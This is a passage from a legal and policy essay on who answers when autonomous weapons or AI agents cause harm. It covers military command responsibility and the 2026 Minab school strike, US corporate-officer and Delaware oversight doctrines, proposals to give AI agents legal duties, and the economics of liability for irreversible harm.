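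States could amend the doctrine of command responsibility to cover machines, but Spadaro advises against it because whoever was supposedly in control would then always be liable, whatever they had known or intended. Criminal lawyers generally hold that there should be no punishment without fault, and some think the doctrine already strains that principle by convicting superiors of their subordinates' crimes.

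Command responsibility still applies when a human subordinate commits the crime. If an operator uses an autonomous weapon to massacre villagers and the operator's commander knows and does nothing, the commander is liable. The same is true in principle of a programmer and the programmer's superior, although programmers often work in peacetime, and prosecutors would have to connect that work to a particular crime in a particular war. But if the weapon acts so independently that its operator never forms a guilty intention, the operator has committed no crime, and the commander is not liable either.

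### The weapon as an innocent instrument

In a 2016 chapter on autonomous weapons, Neha Jain considers using the doctrine of innocent agency instead. Under this doctrine, if a poisoner gets an unsuspecting nurse to give a fatal injection, the poisoner is the murderer and the nurse is an innocent instrument. Treating the weapon like the nurse avoids most of the difficulties above. The weapon need not be a subordinate, have a guilty mind or be punishable, because the commander commits the crime.

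Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a person who uses an unwitting agent to commit a crime is guilty of it, like a poisoner who has a nurse give an injection that only he knows is lethal. The doctrine applies to a commander who wants civilians dead, or who sends a weapon into a crowded market knowing that it will attack whoever is there. Such a commander is probably guilty under ordinary rules anyway, as if he had fired a missile at the market. The doctrine does not apply to a commander who was merely careless unless the crime itself covers carelessness, and most war crimes require more.

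### What a commander should have known

In the 2021 article *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer, makes better use of the doctrine by focusing on what it requires of commanders before anything goes wrong. Diplomats often say that autonomous weapons need "meaningful human control" but disagree about what that means. Miller defines it as the control a commander needs to command responsibly. The commander must be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do, limit at least when and where it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected.

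Miller imagines an anti-tank weapon that mistakes civilian objects for tanks slightly more often than a person would. Its commander could restrict it to roads far from towns, use it when traffic is light, and put up roadblocks to keep civilians away. Closer to a town, she might forbid it to fire near hospitals or have a person supervise it. Because the enemy may jam the supervisor's connection, she would also have to decide beforehand whether the weapon should continue or stop if it loses contact. Military lawyers have arrived at much the same advance limits as software engineers.

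Miller accepts that a commander who does all this would not be liable if the weapon still did something nobody could have foreseen. He compares the case to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of an unexpected fault. But he thinks a failure can be unforeseeable only once. Afterwards she has to find out what went wrong, and if she keeps using the weapon regardless, she may be criminally liable. Spadaro similarly thinks that a first malfunction puts both operator and commander on notice. The commander may then have to take the weapon out of service until it is fixed.

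A fast weapon can do a lot of harm through a single unforeseeable failure before the commander learns of it. Suppose 200 drones share a fault that makes one attack in a thousand hit civilians, each drone attacks every ten minutes, and the first report of a mistake takes six hours to reach the commander. By then the drones have made 7,200 attacks, about seven of which have hit civilians, and all seven are part of the first failure, which she could not have foreseen. A complex system may also fail in a new way each time, so one failure gives little warning of the next. Investigators may also be unable to explain why an AI system did what it did, in which case Miller says the commander will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

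A known error rate can make a commander close to certain that a weapon will hit civilians. ICC appeal judges have held that the usual requirement of intent and knowledge means being virtually certain of the result. If a weapon mistakes a civilian car for a tank once in 500 attacks, a commander who orders 2,000 attacks should expect about four such mistakes, and the chance of none is under 2%.

A commander who uses an autonomous weapon knowing that it sometimes hits civilians by mistake is probably not a war criminal for that reason alone. The law of war allows some expected harm to civilians if it is not excessive compared with the military advantage, and an attack aimed at a tank does not count as an attack directed at a car it hits by mistake. The error rate matters mainly because it shows which precautions the commander should take. If the rate is so high that nobody could reliably direct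 the weapon at a military target under any conditions, any use of it is unlawful.

Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that critics of autonomous weapons overstate the accountability gap. A comparison with human soldiers supports him. A pilot who honestly mistakes a bus for a troop carrier normally commits no war crime, and neither does the pilot's commander, so no individual is criminally liable for many of the deaths that wars already cause. The comparison is persuasive for single mistakes but less reassuring when thousands of copies of a weapon share the same fault.

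### The captain and the ship

Armed forces can also hold commanders to account without convicting them of anything. By tradition, a US Navy captain answers for the whole ship, including decisions by subordinates. In *The Culture of Command*, Pyle (2019) calls this rule the "responsibility of command" to distinguish it from the criminal doctrine. Pyle examines the rule through the case of the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald*, which lost seven sailors when it collided with the container ship *ACX Crystal* in busy waters near Japan early on 17 June 2017.

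The captain and his second in command had gone to bed. Two junior officers on watch misidentified the *Crystal* and decided not to change course, although the rules required the *Fitzgerald* to keep clear. They recognised the danger about a minute before the collision. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the watch, failed to call the captain as Navy procedures required.

The Navy removed the captain, his second in command and the ship's senior enlisted sailor that August. After another destroyer, the USS *John S. McCain*, hit a tanker the same month, the Navy also dismissed the admiral in charge of the Seventh Fleet. The first destroyer's officer of the deck later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Prosecutors charged its captain with negligent homicide, dereliction of duty and hazarding a vessel. They dropped the homicide charge in 2018 and the others in 2019, for reasons that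 Pyle says were unrelated to the substance of the charges. The captain received a letter of censure.

The Navy removed the commander within about two months of the collision, while the criminal case against him ended without a verdict almost two years after it. Removing a commander requires much less proof than imprisoning one and does not depend on finding a guilty subordinate, so the Navy's rule is easier to apply to machines.

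Pyle imagines the same collision with an automated system steering. A captain trains his crew but may have had no part in designing the software. Pyle would still hold him responsible, because people are less predictable than machines. If a captain answers for an officer who breaks the rules, he should also answer for a system that behaves as its programmers intended. But the system may not be predictable. A better reason is that the captain decided to leave it in charge and go to bed. If the Navy had forced a bad system on him, the admirals who did so should answer as well. The dismissal of the fleet commander suggests that the Navy can hold officers that senior responsible.

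### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 people killed, including 123 children. In March, officials told reporters that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026).

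*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces attacked more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in the first month. The US military used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources. Senior officials said it identified priority targets and helped choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Maven is not an autonomous weapon, since commanders approved the strikes. The pace of attack does not show how long anyone spent checking each target, because planners can prepare targets before a war begins.

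Most explanations of the strike come from anonymous officials, and they differ. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says the military believed the site was an Iranian naval base. Cohen's sources say senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, and two of the sources put this down to "expediency". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* account in which an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and separate computer systems did not share information. The difference matters legally because commanders who bypass a warning know there is a risk, while those who never receive a note can at most be at fault for not having known.

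The role of AI is also unclear. O'Connor writes that the causes given in media reports include over-reliance on AI, old intelligence and ignored warnings. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that investigators looked into whether AI was to blame. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. But The Decoder's article reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

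Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. This claim may be hard to check for individual strikes because the military may not record which ones used AI, a problem that Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'* raises.

The Pentagon's inquiry has not publicly settled the matter. A general from outside Central Command, which runs the war, led the inquiry and submitted findings in April. In July, Cohen reported that Central Command was still holding them and that nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry replaced that review and that failures going back years had caused the delay. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release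 findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Congress is an obvious forum for questioning the commanders, but it can't question them properly without knowing what they did.

If the people who approved the strike believed the school was a naval base, it may be impossible to prove that anyone deliberately attacked civilians, even if somebody was very careless. Command responsibility would then fail for lack of an underlying crime, as it does with an autonomous weapon. Some rules require less than deliberate intent. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", which the Red Cross commentary on the protocol interprets to include recklessness. But the United States has not ratified the protocol, and whether anyone was reckless depends on who saw the warnings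 and what they did next.

### Making the state pay

Attackers also have a duty to take precautions, such as doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Spadaro points out that breaking this duty is not in itself an international crime but can make the state responsible. A state answers for its armed forces whether or not any particular soldier is guilty. The claimant must show that the conduct was the state's and that it broke one of the state's obligations. Using an autonomous weapon would be the state's conduct even if nobody could explain why the weapon fired.

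Finding a court is much harder. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and victims cannot bring cases themselves. O'Connor compares Minab with the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Iran went to the court in 1989, but the United States settled in 1996, so the court never ruled on who had done wrong. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

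There may also be no breach if a commander takes every feasible precaution and an autonomous weapon still kills civilians by mistake. The state may then owe their families nothing. Rebecca Crootof argued in 2016 for a law of "war torts" for autonomous weapons. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. Under this proposal, states would be strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war involving these weapons, even if no person had acted intentionally or recklessly. In a 2022 article, Crootof proposed that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts of war.

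War torts would help victims more than the other routes would, because victims would not have to reconstruct a commander's state of mind from classified records. War torts would do less to make commanders explain themselves, since taxpayers would fund the compensation, so the state would still need something like the Navy's rule to deal with the people in charge. The idea is also still a proposal, and the states with the most advanced weapons have little reason to accept it.

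Governments may at least agree on what commanders must do with these weapons. At a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, they decided to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to produce a text. They left open whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The United States had wanted a five-year process ending in a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If a binding rule required limits on time and area for every weapon, an injured state could claim a clear breach when those limits were missing, whereas a nonbinding rule would only help it argue that such limits had been a feasible precaution.

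## Law for company directors and officers who did not see the act

Company leaders, like military commanders, are usually somewhere else when something goes wrong. Suppose a drug wholesaler uses AI agents to run its warehouses at night. At 2 a.m., while the chief executive is asleep, a refrigerator fails and an agent misreads the temperature log. Within a minute, the agents have approved 4,000 boxes of spoiled insulin for shipment. Several patients end up in hospital.

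Holding her liable usually requires connecting the agents' act to the company, and then connecting the company to her. The first step mostly determines whether the patients receive any money, while the second determines whether anyone in charge loses anything, since the company's payments come from its shareholders or its insurer. American law has the best-developed doctrines for the second step.

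### From the agents to the company

If a human warehouse worker had carelessly misread the log, the wholesaler would be vicariously liable, and the patients would not have to prove that the company itself was careless. When software makes the same mistake, there may be no wrong for which the company can be vicariously liable. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) says this is because the law gives AI agents no duties to breach, and compares telling them to follow the law to telling cows to follow it.

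The patients can still sue the wholesaler for its own negligence, such as never testing the agents on a failed refrigerator. But they would have to show what the company did wrong, using internal records they have never seen. A company might therefore reduce its legal risk by replacing its warehouse staff with software.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by using a program in place of a person. They propose two methods that courts already use when they cannot tell what a person was thinking, or when a defendant, such as a company, has no single mind. A court can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it can disregard intention and apply an objective standard. That standard would usually be reasonable care, but it would be strict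 liability where people already face it, and the highest level of care where a program does the work of a trustee. The people and companies using the program would be responsible when it fell short of the standard.

Ayres and Balkin justify this by arguing that the law asks what defendants actually thought mainly to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors in online threat cases to show that the speaker had some awareness of the threat, partly because people might otherwise censor themselves. A program has no freedom to protect, though its developers do. They may withdraw a useful product if they have to pay for every mistake, but Ayres and Balkin usually ask them only for reasonable precautions. If a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, they would treat the chatbot like a badly designed product. A court would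 ask how carefully the designers chose the training material, tested the model, filtered its output and fixed known problems.

Contract law has already gone further. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about it or reviewed it, so a company cannot escape a contract its software made merely by showing that nobody knew about it.

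The standard of reasonable care is less clear for an AI agent. *Acting with AI* (2026) objects that judging an AI's outputs requires knowledge of machine learning that most judges and juries lack. It proposes judging instead whether the design makes the system check its constraints and ask for confirmation at important points, and whether the logs can show when the system drifted from its task. A single permission prompt at setup would not be enough for an agent that runs for weeks.

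The objection is overstated for the insulin case, because jurors don't need to know anything about neural networks to ask whether a careful warehouse worker would have approved the boxes. The objection is more persuasive for acts that no worker could perform, such as coordinating a thousand copies of oneself.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises two further difficulties. Courts often limit liability to foreseeable harm, which may not suit agents whose behaviour is highly unpredictable. Agency law also holds specialists to a higher standard, so an agent built for pharmacies might be held to a stricter one than a general-purpose agent doing the same work. Well-resourced companies might then avoid building specialised agents, leaving them to companies that build worse ones. Basing the standard on the task rather than the type of agent would avoid this second problem.

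### Giving the agents duties

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes making AI agents "legal actors", with duties but no rights. The law would attribute actions to the agent itself and judge whether those actions breached its duties. O'Keefe and colleagues see no logical obstacle to imposing duties without granting rights, since the law already protects young children while expecting little of them. They think that if a knife could detect that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

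Those who propose giving AI agents legal duties without rights acknowledge that the historical example is slavery, which they reject as a model. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) points to a less troubling precedent in Spanish law, a category of entities without legal personality. But Hernandez Delgado doubts that AI agents will reliably keep obeying the law.

If the wholesaler's agent had a duty of care, it would have breached that duty by approving the insulin, and the wholesaler could be held liable as it would be for an employee's breach. A simpler test is whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. That test would be enough for the insulin case and for much of what agents do now. O'Keefe prefers giving agents actual duties because comparing them with humans will become harder once agents routinely copy themselves, erase their own memories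 or deal with hundreds of people at once. The comparison also cannot work for a law that applies only to AI.

Critics worry that this would shield people from responsibility. Daniel Leufer argued in 2020 that attributing agency to AI hides the human agency behind it. The wholesaler might tell the patients that its agent broke the law but the company did not. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and users are creating and directing a new kind of actor, and should have their own duty to ensure that it follows the law. This answers the objection only if lawmakers enact that duty as well as the agent's. An agent has no money and cannot go to prison, so the patients would gain nothing by showing that it broke the law if nobody else had to answer for the breach.

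Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), thinks the main problem is enforcement, which the debate about legal status misses. For two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such person. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also want courts to attribute an agent's conduct to people without making the agent a legal person, and offer factors for deciding when that conduct counts as intentional. In the insulin case, Ayres and Balkin's approach would achieve much the same result as new duties for agents, with less change to the law.

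Some harms involve no legal breach. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that agents could make rapid decisions that are individually harmless but destructive together. If thousands of wholesalers' agents each bought slightly more insulin than they needed, a hospital might run out even though every purchase was lawful. There would then be no wrong to attribute to a company or the person running it.

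### Officers who had the power to prevent a violation

Company officers are normally liable for wrongs they commit, order or take part in, and not automatically for every wrong by their company. The responsible corporate officer doctrine, an exception in American criminal law, allows a court to convict an officer who had the power to prevent a violation and failed to, even without proof that the officer knew about it.

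The doctrine comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some shipments contained adulterated or misbranded drugs, which the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 prohibits. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Buffalo Pharmacal Co*, Dotterweich had no personal connection with the shipments and had only told employees in general terms to fill doctors' orders. The jury convicted him but could not agree on a verdict for the company. The trial court fined him $500 on each of three counts, suspended payment on two, and put him on probation for 60 days.

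The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. The majority accepted that the law could be harsh on an officer who was unaware of any wrongdoing, but thought Congress had chosen to put the risk on people who could at least inform themselves rather than on a helpless public. It refused to define which employees the doctrine covers and left that to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Murphy, who later dissented in Yamashita's case, objected that guilt is personal and that Congress had not clearly authorised punishing someone who neither took part in the offence nor knew of it.

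John Park ran Acme Markets, which had about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about unsanitary conditions in the Philadelphia warehouse, and in late 1971 its inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore one. After a second letter, Park consulted the company's vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. Inspectors returned in March 1972 and found improvements, but also more food contaminated by rodents. Park testified that he did not think he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

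The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction in 1975. Prosecutors have to show that an officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation, or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. The officer's main duty is to put measures in place to prevent violations. The Act does not demand what is "objectively impossible", so an officer can argue that he was powerless. He must produce some evidence of this, but the government still has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to act. Park's defence that he relied on dependable subordinates was weak because largely the same people had been responsible for sanitation in Philadelphia, and he knew what had happened there.

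Jack DeCoster, who owned the Iowa company Quality Egg, and his son Peter, its chief operating officer, both went to prison. The company had about five million laying hens. According to the Eighth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), salmonella tests of the hens and barns came back positive more and more often over several years, but the company tested its eggs only once before a new federal rule took effect in July 2010. Health officials estimated that contaminated eggs made about 56,000 people ill that year. Inspectors found rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters, and employees had bribed a government inspector to release low-grade eggs.

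The DeCosters pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour but said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. Each received three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. They appealed, arguing that the constitution did not allow prison for an offence they had not knowingly committed. The Eighth Circuit rejected this argument two to one. Judge Murphy wrote in the main opinion that the law was punishing them for their own failure to prevent the violation, which made their liability different from vicarious liability. Judge Gruender agreed with the result but wrote separately that such a conviction requires negligence. Judge Beam dissented because prosecutors had conceded that nobody at the company knew the eggs were contaminated. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. Liskow's *U.S. Supreme Court's Decision Not to Take Certiorari* notes that this left the doctrine in place.

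In practice, this doctrine looks closer to negligence than to strict liability, which is what lawyers often call it. Park had received a warning about another warehouse, and the DeCosters had years of bad test results. Dotterweich is the only one of the four whose fault is hard to identify, and his punishment was mostly a fine.

### Limited scope and uncertain use

The doctrine applies to certain public-welfare laws, where legislators have decided that the danger to the public justifies dispensing with proof of guilty knowledge. Food, drugs and medical devices are the main examples. The Clean Water Act also names responsible corporate officers among those it can punish, although prosecutors must prove negligence or knowledge for its principal crimes. If the wholesaler's chief executive ran a travel company instead, and its agents cancelled 4,000 bookings overnight, the doctrine would not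 apply. The argument about a helpless public might justify extending it to other fast systems, but courts would need a new statute to do so. (Britain makes some named managers answerable for their areas of financial firms, under its senior managers regime.)

Court opinions show that prosecutors can use the *Park* doctrine, but not how often they do. The law firm Skadden (2018) describes these cases as rare in the three decades after *Park*, followed by a revival. In 2020 a judge sentenced Shaun Thaxter, former chief executive of the drug company Indivior, to six months in prison over the marketing of an opioid treatment. Ropes & Gray's *CEO Sentenced to Six Months in Prison After Park Doctrine Plea* (2020) still called the doctrine "rarely used". Daoust and Johnson, in *United States v. Winslow*, cite the prosecution of three top executives of Magellan Diagnostics as a sign that the government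 is still willing to use it. None of these sources counts the executives whom prosecutors could have charged but didn't, so they cannot establish how likely an officer is to face charges.

President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, disfavours strict liability crimes in regulations. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says prosecutors should prioritise people who knowingly break rules and cause significant harm. Sidley's *Strict Liability in the Crosshairs* (2025) traces this policy to an order from Trump's first term that President Biden revoked. The 2025 order does not repeal the statute or overrule *Park*, and prosecutions of individuals have continued. Cooley's *DOJ Targets Failure to Report Adverse Events* (2026) reports that the Justice Department charged the chief regulatory officer of the medical device company ExThera, who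 was less senior than the chief executives the department has sometimes prosecuted under the doctrine.

### The oversight duty in Delaware

Most of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts recognise an oversight duty that requires directors and officers to try in good faith to set up reporting systems and respond to warnings. Shareholders usually enforce this duty through a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors or officers on the company's behalf. Any money goes to the company, so the patients who received the spoiled insulin would get nothing from such a suit.

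Directors' duty of oversight is often called the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company that paid about $250 million to resolve claims, including claims that it had paid doctors for referring patients. Chancellor William Allen held that directors could be liable for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system. He also called this perhaps the hardest claim in company law for a plaintiff to win, and approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing.

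The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty of oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and described two ways to breach it. Directors may utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or they may set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring warnings. Either way, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. The bank in that case, AmSouth, had paid $50 million because employees failed to report suspicious transactions, but its board had a compliance programme and received reports, so the claim against the directors failed. Directors who try to set up and monitor a system can therefore avoid liability even if the system turns out to be poor.

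*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a claim can get past the first stage. Blue Bell Creameries made essentially one product, ice cream. In 2015 listeria from its factories killed three people, and the company had to recall all its products. Managers had received several warnings, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell argued that it complied with food regulations and that managers told the board about operations generally. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough for a risk so central to the business.

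In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled, in a case about McDonald's, that officers have a duty of oversight, as directors do. Shareholders alleged that the company's head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. An officer's duty normally covers only the officer's own area, but a chief executive's covers the whole company. Laster dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors that March because they had responded to the warnings, though not very successfully.

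### What Boeing's board did not monitor

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The original design relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A similar failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight killed 157 people on 10 March 2019. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, and the grounding in the United States lasted 20 months.

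MCAS was simple software with a fixed job, unlike an AI agent, but Boeing's board was in much the same position as the board of a company that deploys an agent. No director could have intervened in either flight, so the shareholders who sued, led by pension funds from New York and Colorado, focused on what the board had set up beforehand and what it did between the crashes.

Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn ruled in September 2021 that Boeing shareholders' claim against the company's directors could proceed. At this stage she had to accept well-supported allegations as true. The complaint, which drew on internal board documents, alleged that no committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not regularly discuss it. It also alleged that managers were not required to report to the board on safety and that employees had no established way to get safety complaints to the board.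 The board did receive reports about the 737 MAX, but these mostly concerned production and competition.

Boeing pointed out that its managers dealt with safety and worked with the Federal Aviation Administration. Zurn held that this did not show the board itself had tried to monitor safety. She also treated the first crash as a warning. The board's first call about it came more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. The directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe and were slow to investigate for themselves. The allegations therefore supported both kinds of breach described in *Stone*.

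The directors settled the case before trial for $237.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the agreement in February 2022. Insurers paid the money to Boeing. The settlement was little more than 1% of the roughly $20 billion that the crashes had cost the company. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with safety expertise and to create an ombudsman programme for employees to raise safety concerns.

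No senior Boeing executive was prosecuted over the two 737 MAX crashes. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. A federal judge dismissed the case against Boeing in November 2025 at the government's request. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive during both crashes, lost his job in December 2019 but kept stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million. He later paid $1 million to settle a claim that he had misled investors.

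If a law like the one on eggs had covered aircraft, prosecutors would not have needed to prove that Muilenburg knew about the deception. They could have asked whether he had the power to prevent a violation and failed to use it. That might have been easier to prove, though he could have replied that the pilots had hidden the problem from him as well.

### Applying both tests to the chief executive

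The wholesaler's chief executive could face prosecution under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and, if the company is incorporated in Delaware, a shareholder suit. Her legal position depends mostly on what she did before the night of the failure.

| What happened before | Responsible officer doctrine | Delaware oversight duty |
|---|---|---|
| She never arranged for anyone to report the agents' errors | Probably liable | Possibly liable, if she knew she was neglecting her job |
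| She received three reports of misread temperature logs and ignored them | Probably liable, with a greater risk of prison | Probably liable |
| She had an honest but badly designed reporting system | Possibly liable, if reasonable care would have improved it | Probably not liable |
| She had tested the agents, limited what they could approve and corrected earlier errors, but this failure was new | Probably not liable | Not liable |

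Under *Park*, an officer's liability depends on whether she could have prevented the violation in the first place. A good lawyer would argue that this officer was powerless, because the agents approved the boxes in a minute while she was asleep. But she could have required a second temperature reading or capped the number of boxes the agents could approve without a person. If such limits were available, the agents' speed is a weak defense and may even count against her, since she knew that nobody could intervene in time.

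Prosecutors could take this reasoning too far by arguing that any chief executive had the power to prevent the violation by refusing to use the agents at all. No executive could then claim to have been powerless. The Supreme Court's language about reasonable care points to a narrower test, under which a court would ask what a careful executive would have done with agents like these. If no reasonable precaution would have prevented the shipment, she should have a defence.

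An executive's state of mind matters more in a Delaware court. An executive who sincerely believes a useless dashboard is adequate has probably not acted in bad faith. Ordinary oversight cases also involve problems that developed over months or years, whereas an AI system that makes 864,000 wrong decisions a day would make about 78 million in the 90 days between quarterly board meetings. A board can satisfy its formal duty by asking for regular reports, but those reports would prevent much of the harm only if they triggered automatic stops.

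The responsible officer doctrine can reach leaders who should have known, while Delaware law generally protects those who did not realise they were failing in their duty of oversight. This difference resembles the one between the International Criminal Court's tests for military commanders and civilian superiors. Delaware's oversight duty is still somewhat stricter than the test for civilian superiors, because a leader who deliberately avoids setting up any reporting can be liable without having disregarded a particular warning.

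### Why leaders seldom pay

Shareholders who sue directors over the actions of AI agents must first overcome the business judgment rule. Under this rule, Delaware courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest, even if it turns out badly. The rule normally protects a decision to deploy risky AI agents because they save money. Shareholders have a better chance if they can show that the board never considered how to monitor the agents, or that the company knowingly broke the law, which the rule does not protect.

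Before suing on the company's behalf, shareholders must either ask the board to sue or show that the directors could not decide fairly. To show this, they need specific facts, which they must usually find without the evidence-gathering powers of a full lawsuit. In the Blue Bell and Boeing cases, shareholders first used a Delaware law that lets them inspect company records. Lawmakers narrowed that law in 2025, mainly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. An agent's logs or an engineer's warning about the agent may now be harder to obtain.

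Directors and officers may pay nothing even when a claim against them succeeds. Delaware allows a company to indemnify directors and officers who acted in good faith, which means paying their legal costs and some other losses. A company generally cannot cover a settlement in a derivative suit, because the money would be going back to the company, but it can buy insurance that does. These policies commonly exclude deliberate fraud only after a final court judgment, so both sides have a reason to settle earlier. Insurance can compensate the company while the people responsible suffer little more than embarrassment. It cannot protect an officer from prison, so the responsible officer doctrine is a greater threat than its fines alone would make it.

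Government leaders have further protection. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that, because of immunities and indemnities, lawsuits against officials give them little incentive to prevent an AI agent from breaking the law. They suggest that Congress could let people sue the federal government itself when its AI agents break the law and harm them. That would help victims, but taxpayers would pay, as they would for war torts.

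Founder control makes it harder for a company to discipline its own leaders. A founder who holds most of the votes can choose the directors who are supposed to supervise him, and other shareholders cannot vote him out. They can still bring some claims in court. Meta's shareholders sued Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the company's votes, and other directors over failures to protect users' privacy. The defendants settled for $190 million on the second day of the trial in July 2025, before the court had heard full testimony about the failures.

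A company can also move to a state whose law suits its leaders better. Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. Texas then allowed companies to require shareholders to hold up to 3% of the stock before bringing a derivative suit, and Tesla adopted the full 3% requirement in May 2025. A 3% stake in Tesla is worth tens of billions of dollars, so very few investors could bring an oversight claim alone.

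## Economic models of liability when harm cannot be undone

Economists who study liability mostly ask which legal rule would lead a company to take the right precautions before an accident, not who is to blame. They assume that the company cares about money and can estimate the odds of an accident. This approach suits fast systems, because a company's leaders can do little once an accident has begun. It suits irreversible harm less well, because the basic theory relies on someone paying afterwards.

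### Why a company may turn down a worthwhile precaution

The Harvard economist Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls a precaution cost-justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a company runs an AI system that could cause a catastrophe. Let x be its yearly spending on care, p(x) the yearly chance of catastrophe at that level of spending, and H the harm. Society does best if the company chooses the x that minimises

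**x + p(x) × H**

If the company must pay for all the harm it causes, this sum is also its own cost, so it will choose the same x without any regulator telling it to. Economists call this effect deterrence. But a company cannot pay more than it has. With assets of A, it minimises

**x + p(x) × min(A, H)**

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two. A company whose assets are too small to pay for the harm it might cause is judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

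Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and the company liable for it has $10 billion. A precaution costing $200 million a year would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%. This would reduce the expected harm to society by $500 million a year (0.5% of $100 billion), but the company's own expected loss by only $50 million (0.5% of $10 billion). The company therefore declines the precaution, which leaves society $300 million a year worse off.

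These figures are invented, and no real company knows its risk to within half a percentage point, but the gap between the two calculations does not depend on knowing the risk exactly. With these figures, a $200 million precaution is worthwhile for society if it lowers the yearly risk by more than 0.2 percentage points, but worthwhile for the company only if it lowers the risk by more than 2 percentage points. A rational company that obeys every court judgment will still skip any precaution between those thresholds. The model cannot be used to determine whether a particular safety measure falls in that range.

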